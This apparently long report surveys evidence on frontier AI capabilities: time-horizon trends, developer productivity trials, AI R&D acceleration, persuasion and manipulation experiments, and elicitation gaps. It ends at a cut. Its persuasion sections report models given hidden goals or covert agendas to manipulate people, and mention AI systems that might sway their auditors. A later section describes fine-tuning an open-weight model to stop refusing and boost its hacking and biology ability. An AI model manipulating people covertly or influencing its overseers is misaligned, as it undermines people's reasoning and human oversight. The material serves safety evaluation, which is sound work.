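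The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human timings as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

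Equal percentage increases in time horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 2-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

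### Sixteen developers in 2025

In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. They recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

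The result conflicts less with the models' scores than it seems to. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, while Becker's developers knew their code well. A job that takes a newcomer two hours might take such a developer twenty minutes, and explaining it to a model and checking the answer could take most of those twenty minutes.

Some developers also withheld some work from the trial. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* didn't submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, or large open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more.

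### Why METR had to change the design

This problem became much worse when METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR still thought that the AI of late 2025 had probably made developers faster, and that the true gain could be much larger than its estimates.

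Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the 18% as a finding, because METR considered the data too compromised. Many developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they stayed out of an experiment that might have required them to work without it. Those who took part probably gained less from AI than those who refused. Tasks are also hard to time when a developer leaves an AI agent working on one and turns to something else.

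The effect seems to vary a good deal between tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* puts the gains at 5 to 25% in different contexts, compared with about 6% overall. The paper also gives an overall gain of 20%, but that figure rests on assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large gain, to test how much selection might have lowered the estimate.

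METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a model-training script and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of work, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants couldn't hold back important tasks from the study. The pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. It is still strong evidence that the slowdown measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 affect working speed.

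The pilot compares people using an older model with people using a newer one, which neither the 2025 trial nor the Active Site trial in biology did. METR could repeat it with five or six models to see whether the models' time horizons predict how much faster people finish.

### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

METR scores its standard tasks automatically, usually by running a program that checks the result. In real projects, a maintainer also decides whether to merge the code into the shared version. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or will cause trouble later.

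METR has tested whether AI-written code that passes automatic tests is also good enough to merge. In 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to merge. In 2026 METR asked maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real software fixes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human-written code.

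The test scores overstated how often those models could finish a job alone. They were a better guide to how often a model could produce something useful, since a developer may need only a few minutes to fix code that a maintainer would reject. Unlike human contributors, the models also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. These comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, and the share of acceptable code may well have risen since.

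### Choosing the right experiment

Merged code is a reasonable criterion for a software project but a poorer one for research, because a researcher can write excellent code for an experiment that isn't worth running. Researchers call the ability to choose worthwhile experiments "research taste".

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each task had at least two experts with directly relevant experience, who first spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the field. Experts and models designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming, so a model couldn't win by programming better. The experts could not use AI for the thinking.

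Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The best of several experts is a demanding standard. But each participant received a defined problem with a measurable goal, whereas a research leader has to decide which problems to work on.

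Models have done worse on tasks that depend on expert judgment of an idea's quality. Anthropic built 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that a human researcher would agree with its expert labels 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time at its highest effort setting. With only 92 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November update had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

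The models' taste might be worse on questions without a measurable answer, or the experts' preferences might be a poor standard, since the research they prefer may not be the research that turns out well. Testing this would mean carrying out the proposals and seeing which succeeded, and nobody has enough results yet. Until then, *TasteVal* is good evidence that models can search efficiently for the answer to a given problem, but weak evidence that they could run a research programme.

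### When other steps limit the work

A model can do very well on coding tasks and still add little to the pace of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on coding and 50 on other things, such as discussing ideas and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 days and the whole project takes 55. The total speed-up is 100/55, or about 1.8.

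If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, Amdahl's law gives a total speed-up of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

| Share of the work AI speeds up | That share 10 times faster | That share instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI has made half the work ten times faster, making that half a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 times to just under 2. Coding scores could rise sharply with almost no change in the pace of research. If the next model instead extended the tenfold speed-up to 80% of all the work, the pace would roughly double. Testing the steps that models can't yet do is therefore more useful for predicting an acceleration than extending the coding tests. A small speed-up today is also poor evidence that the next one will be small.

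The arithmetic assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may change it. When code takes less time to write, a researcher can try ideas that would previously have taken too long to program. In another simple model, output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share of the effort. If coding's share is one half, eight times as much code would multiply output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

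Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that coding agents must still have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. His argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half the new lines were padding, the simple model's figure would fall from 2.8 to 2.

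### What companies and workers report

Workers usually report large gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked, and they thought it had tripled their speed. Looking back, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when Becker's developers believed AI was speeding them up although it was slowing them down. METR's staff, who knew about that mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

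Anthropic staff estimated an average speedup from AI of 4 times in an internal survey in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group compares this with a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole. The staff may be overestimating, as the developers in Becker's study did. They may also be answering a narrower question, about how much faster they do the tasks they use AI for. By the formula above, a fourfold speedup on half the work would make the whole only 1.6 times as fast.

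In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also found that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

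More detailed figures followed in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. His 27-hour figure for the best models is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which would make that horizon about 12 minutes. When he compares the same models, the ratio falls to 33. For Google's internal data, it is 41.

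Even a ratio of 33 is large, and the merge studies suggest that this is partly because real tasks are messier and people judge them by stricter standards. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of the requests to an agent were impossible or too vague, no model could score above 80% on tasks of any length. Naam lists the problem of impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. An agent that completes nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours is also much more useful than you would expect from the figure of 12 minutes, provided that someone can quickly tell when it has failed.

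### One company's speed-up

The most thorough outside estimate comes from METR, whose staff examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks in August to October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

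Readers can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

The public part of the estimate is based largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

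The speed-up is an awkward criterion for judging evaluations because METR measured this real-world outcome with test scores. If benchmark gains carry over poorly to messy work, scores could grow twice as fast while useful progress speeds up much less. An independent criterion might be the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of usefulness in real jobs, or the number of research ideas that still help when a company tries them in its largest models. Companies probably have data like this but have strong commercial reasons not to publish it.

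The estimate has already changed some forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times more productive. The formula shows why, since if AI could speed up only half of the process, it would have to make that half about 5.7 times faster to make the whole process 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. The forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

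If METR is right, these forecasters expected too little from the models, while those who predicted the results of the Active Site trial expected far too much. Both groups knew how well the models scored, but they couldn't tell from the scores alone how much the remaining steps in a laboratory or research company would hold the work back.

Anthropic has to make a similar judgement about its own threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said that these models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.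 Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment and saw only the public version, thinks it already has. Anthropic would be well short of the threshold at 1.4 times the old pace and well past it at 2.9 times, and both figures come from the same kind of benchmark data.

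## Persuasion: from survey experiments to real influence campaigns

Researchers can test persuasion on real people and measure within minutes whether those people change their minds. The tests are cheap enough to run on tens of thousands of participants. But researchers recruit the participants and usually pay them to listen. A political campaign has to find an audience and hold its attention, and any change of mind has to last until people act on it.

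### Measuring a change of opinion

In the usual experiment, participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, talk with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, because people may change their answers just from thinking about the question twice.

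*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side on a 0-to-100 scale than the control group did. Talking with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

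Larger models persuaded more, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to choose, from several possible replies, the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one of the GPT-4o versions. A developer that tests only its own largest model could therefore miss persuasive systems that others build cheaply from small ones.

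Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised it from 8.3 points to 10.6.

The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

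### Models against advertisements and professionals

Newer models persuade people more than campaign advertisements do. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Conversations with a model raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate.

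They also tried Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts, which did not help overall. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 points to 20 but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. A tester who used only that instruction would have rated Claude nearly twice as persuasive as GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was slightly more persuasive when the models were simply asked to persuade.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people who persuade professionally or in competitions. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Their advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human typing speed and message length, so it seems to come mostly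 from how much information the models can deliver in a few minutes.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with a model gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more than the control group. This is better evidence than a rating because the money was real, though people may give away a small bonus more readily than their own savings.

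Models have also changed people's views of candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which voters might not know in a real campaign.

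### Testing for manipulation

Google DeepMind has tested for manipulation, a narrower category than persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

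Some participants talked with a model instructed to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked with one that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a control group read one-sided information cards. Participants could then act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They believed these choices were real, but the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

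In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when told to and in 9% when not told to. Yet the two versions usually did not differ significantly in how many people they swayed. Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of participants, but on this evidence it is a poor predictor of whether manipulation will succeed.

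Results in one setting also only weakly predicted results in another. Compared with the cards, the model did best on investments and worst on health. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the gap between topics. Indian participants also responded differently from British and American ones on nearly every measure.

### From a paid conversation to an electorate

A simple formula separates what these experiments measure from what they leave out:

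total influence = people reached × share who engage × lasting effect on each

The lasting effect is usually smaller than the headline result. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In their 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, when the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

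The other two factors depend on the audience. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured engagement by running an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In an earlier experiment with paid participants, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

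Suppose a campaign showed that advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults. About 1.1 million would have a conversation, and 5% of them is about 57,000. If everyone who saw the advertisement had a conversation, 5% would be 6.5 million. The table compares these figures with those for two other methods that Chen and colleagues considered.

| Method | People reached | Share who engage | Lasting effect | People persuaded |
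|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, if everyone took part | 130 million | 100% | 5 points | 6.5 million |
| Chatbot, through paid Meta advertisement | 130 million | 0.9% | 5 points | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | 110,000 | 100% | 5 points | 5,500 |
| YouTube video that viewers cannot skip | 42 million | 100% | 0.05 points | 21,000 |

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and videos about $100, but this comparison depends on their assumption that a chatbot would keep all of its survey effect in the real world and a video only 1%. The 12 experts they asked about videos gave a median estimate of 14%, with answers ranging from 1% to 60%. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. They also counted each new supporter of a policy as a vote, although many people who change their minds about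 tuition fees would not change their vote.

The effect of low engagement is easier to trust because Chen and colleagues measured it. Doubling a model's persuasiveness would double its total effect, but raising engagement from 0.9% to 9% would multiply it by ten. Persuasion tests measure only how much a conversation changes people's minds, so a higher score is weak evidence of a proportionate rise in political influence.

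### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, which it could try to influence without advertising. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with their own chatbot. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

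Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and 21 with the open conversation.

Basic income rarely came up, even though participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end of the study.

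Low exposure explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the 60% who met the message, it averaged only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, roughly a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot also mentioned the policy only in passing, and its influence had weeks to fade, while researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, and opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Hidden persuasion can evidently work when people discuss the subject at length.

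Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, which seems right for a chatbot that must stay unnoticed. But a 1-point shift among 100 million users would be a million people, many more than the Meta advertisement would persuade. The experiment doesn't show whether the shift would be that large, because the 95% interval ran from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

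### Campaigns that OpenAI has caught

Covert influence campaigns don't have to involve conversation. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts from Russia whose users were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases.

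Promoting an institute is very different from holding a nine-minute conversation, so the survey experiments could measure persuasion in conversations accurately and still poorly predict the effects of campaigns like this one. If such a campaign attracts little attention, that is weak evidence that models write unpersuasively, because few people may have seen the material. Wide attention wouldn't show that many people believed it, either.

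These reports cover only campaigns that OpenAI caught. An operator who hid better, or ran an open model on their own computers, would not appear in them and might also have been more successful. OpenAI may also see only part of the campaigns it does catch. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators increasingly seemed to be using several AI models. The operators of one campaign, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models.

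### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

The two companies reached opposite conclusions about whether to set a danger threshold for persuasion. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, lists three tracked areas of capability, which no longer include persuasion. By then, OpenAI had rated its recent models a "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

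OpenAI said that its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and that it has safeguards to support the ban. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

The research on exposure gives some support to OpenAI's decision, because the framework is meant for severe harm and a high persuasion score does not show that a model could sway an electorate. The old rating was also open to criticism because, as Chen and colleagues point out, OpenAI based it mainly on how persuasive people thought messages were, which rarely matches how much the messages change opinions.

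But that is a reason to replace the test rather than stop testing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion entirely, without even keeping it as a subject for research. A ban on political manipulation can limit what users do with a model, but it doesn't show whether the company's next model is much more persuasive.

Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework and reported results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to undermine their reasoning, and that small harms to many people could add up to a large harm to society. They also want developers to measure manipulative behaviour before release. But their experiments caused no real harm, and the researchers counted every change of belief as a success, including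 changes produced by honest argument, so the results can't show how capable a model would have to be to cause severe harm.

Google's decision to keep testing still seems better, because some dangerous persuasion doesn't need a mass audience. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention scams, and AI systems that might influence the people who audit them. The experiments resemble those situations much more closely than they resemble an election, because a fraud victim who is already replying, or an employee whose job is to read a model's explanations, has already seen the message and is paying attention.

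## How much more a model can do than its score shows

A model's score depends partly on how well the tester uses it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best performance anyone could get from it. In Chen, Kalla and Le's study, an instruction to use facts nearly halved GPT-5's persuasiveness. A tester who tried only that instruction would have greatly underestimated how persuasive the model could be.

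Researchers can't measure the full gap between a model's score and the best it could do, because nobody knows what that best is. They can only test the same model again with more effort. If its score rises, the gap was at least as large as the rise. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, a capability claim that leaves out the test set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

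### Prompts, software and ordinary mistakes

Some low scores come from faults that have little to do with ability. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) calls these spurious failures. A program might cut off the end of the task's instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with plenty of its budget left. Each of these has a simple fix that would work on nearly every task, and METR asks testers to make such fixes before they count a task as failed. If a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, METR considers the failure real. It asks testers to try to overcome such failures on practice tasks but leave them in the final score. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested.

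The software around a model can easily make it fail at tasks it could otherwise do. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two hacking competitions in which their group, Palisade Research, ran a track for AI agents in March 2025. For the first, they chose 20 puzzles and expected one of their own agents to solve about half. It solved 14, and five of the other six agents solved 18 or 19. A start-up had spent about 500 hours building one of these five, and an individual had spent 17 hours on another. The prize money came to only $7,500. The agents may have run on different models, which could explain part of the difference.

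Palisade's adaptation of Claude Code was among the successful agents, solving 19 puzzles. In the second competition a week later, it solved only 5 of 62, while the best agent solved 20. About two thirds of these puzzles required agents to interact with outside machines, and Palisade had not built its software for that. Anyone who saw only the second result could have mistaken a limit of the software for a limit of the model.

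Gains from better software can be very large. Petrov and Volkov cite a set of hacking puzzles on which GPT-4o's success rate rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 5% to 100% once it had better tools and several attempts. But researchers tend to cite such cases because the gains were so large, so these cases are a poor guide to the usual gain.

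METR (2024) found less dramatic gains when it tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as programming and answering hard questions. A version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions succeeded on 5% of them, and a later version with that training succeeded on 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, along with a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

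METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. It was easier to make a model less capable, as two open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

### Computing budget

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Newer models keep improving far beyond that, at least at hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on its work with Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

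The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on its hacking puzzles rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget mostly keeps models from finishing the hardest ones. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

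An attacker could get more out of a model by raising its token budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% on simulated networks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and notes that this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. On the hacking tasks, an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10.

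Newer models also benefit more from large token budgets. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the upward trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI keeps the smaller budget in one of its tests so that it can still calculate horizons, but results at that budget understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

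More computing does not help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models more tokens than testers usually allow on five benchmarks that don't test hacking.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
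| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software fixes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are not very surprising, because testers already allow large budgets on those benchmarks and the researchers less than doubled them. The HealthBench result is more informative, because a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference.

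McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps most when a model can use it to search, revise and check its work. A model can run a program or try an exploit and see what happens, but it has no comparable way to check whether its medical advice is sound. A developer therefore cannot assume that the gap it measured in hacking will be the same in biology.

### Repeated attempts

A tester can also spend the budget on many attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. At $10 an attempt, all 20 would cost $200.

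An average success rate of 5% doesn't guarantee this result, because some targets may be much easier than others. The table shows three invented cases with the same average.

| What lies behind the 5% average | Chance of breaking into a random target within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 5% chance against every target | 64% |
| Each attempt has a 10% chance against half the targets and none against the rest | 44% |
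| Every attempt works against one target in twenty and none works against the rest | 5% |

A tester can tell these cases apart by running each task many times and reporting the results task by task.

The 64% matters in practice if an attacker can recognise a success and if failures have few consequences. Both conditions hold for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, who can test each suspected flaw without anyone seeing the failures. On a live network, a failure may set off an alarm. If each failed attempt had a 10% chance of ending the attack, the chance of success within 20 attempts would fall from 64% to 33%. In a laboratory, a failed attempt can waste weeks of work, and a novice with twenty written plans may not know which is sound.

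McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers to questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose by 25 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without this feedback. Even the 9-point gain may overstate the benefit to a user, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the answers was right, and a user without the answer key might not know which one to believe.

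In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company released in 2025 for anyone to download. Extrapolating from its results, they estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-resourced group might manage this when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

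### Further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. Before the release of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible in biology and hacking.

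In biology, the training made a large difference. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, but after the training it did better than the human expert baseline. Refusals accounted for much of that gap, but the training also increased the model's ability. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

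Further training hardly improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused those tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such general skills. No version of the model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. None of the several other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

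The retrained model generally did no better than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Testing the strengthened model was much more informative than testing only the released one, whose zero on biological threats would have been badly misleading. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple agent software and had no examples of newly discovered real-world flaws to train on, so outsiders could have improved the model's performance further after its release.

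### Knowledge that a hint brings out

A model can also have the knowledge it needs and fail to use it. In the LabBench study of laboratory decisions, Reilly and colleagues selected five important decisions that every model had got wrong. They added one sentence to each task to draw GPT-6 Astra's attention to evidence it already had, without giving the answer. The model then got all five decisions right, and its average score on these tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

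In one task, four of the five models designed the right experiment but ranked it second. With the hint to rank first the experiment that could "tell a cause from a bystander", Astra's score rose from 20% to 75%. In another task, the hint corrected the main decision but raised the score only from 35% to 40%.

Astra attempted each hinted task only once, and the researchers had chosen decisions that the models had failed, so some of the improvement could be luck. But luck is unlikely to explain why all five decisions were corrected. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, also offers to produce this kind of data for others, which may give them a stake in the result.

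It is less clear how much of this improvement belongs in the elicitation gap. A user could add the advice about causes and bystanders to every prompt without knowing the answer, so a tester could reasonably treat the failure it fixes as spurious. Another hint explained how to judge one kind of measurement. Under METR's guidelines, a failure is real if fixing it takes advice specific to the task. The person who writes such a hint contributes some of the expertise, so the result is a better guide to what an expert could do with the model than to what the model could do alone.

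### Skilled attackers and struggling users

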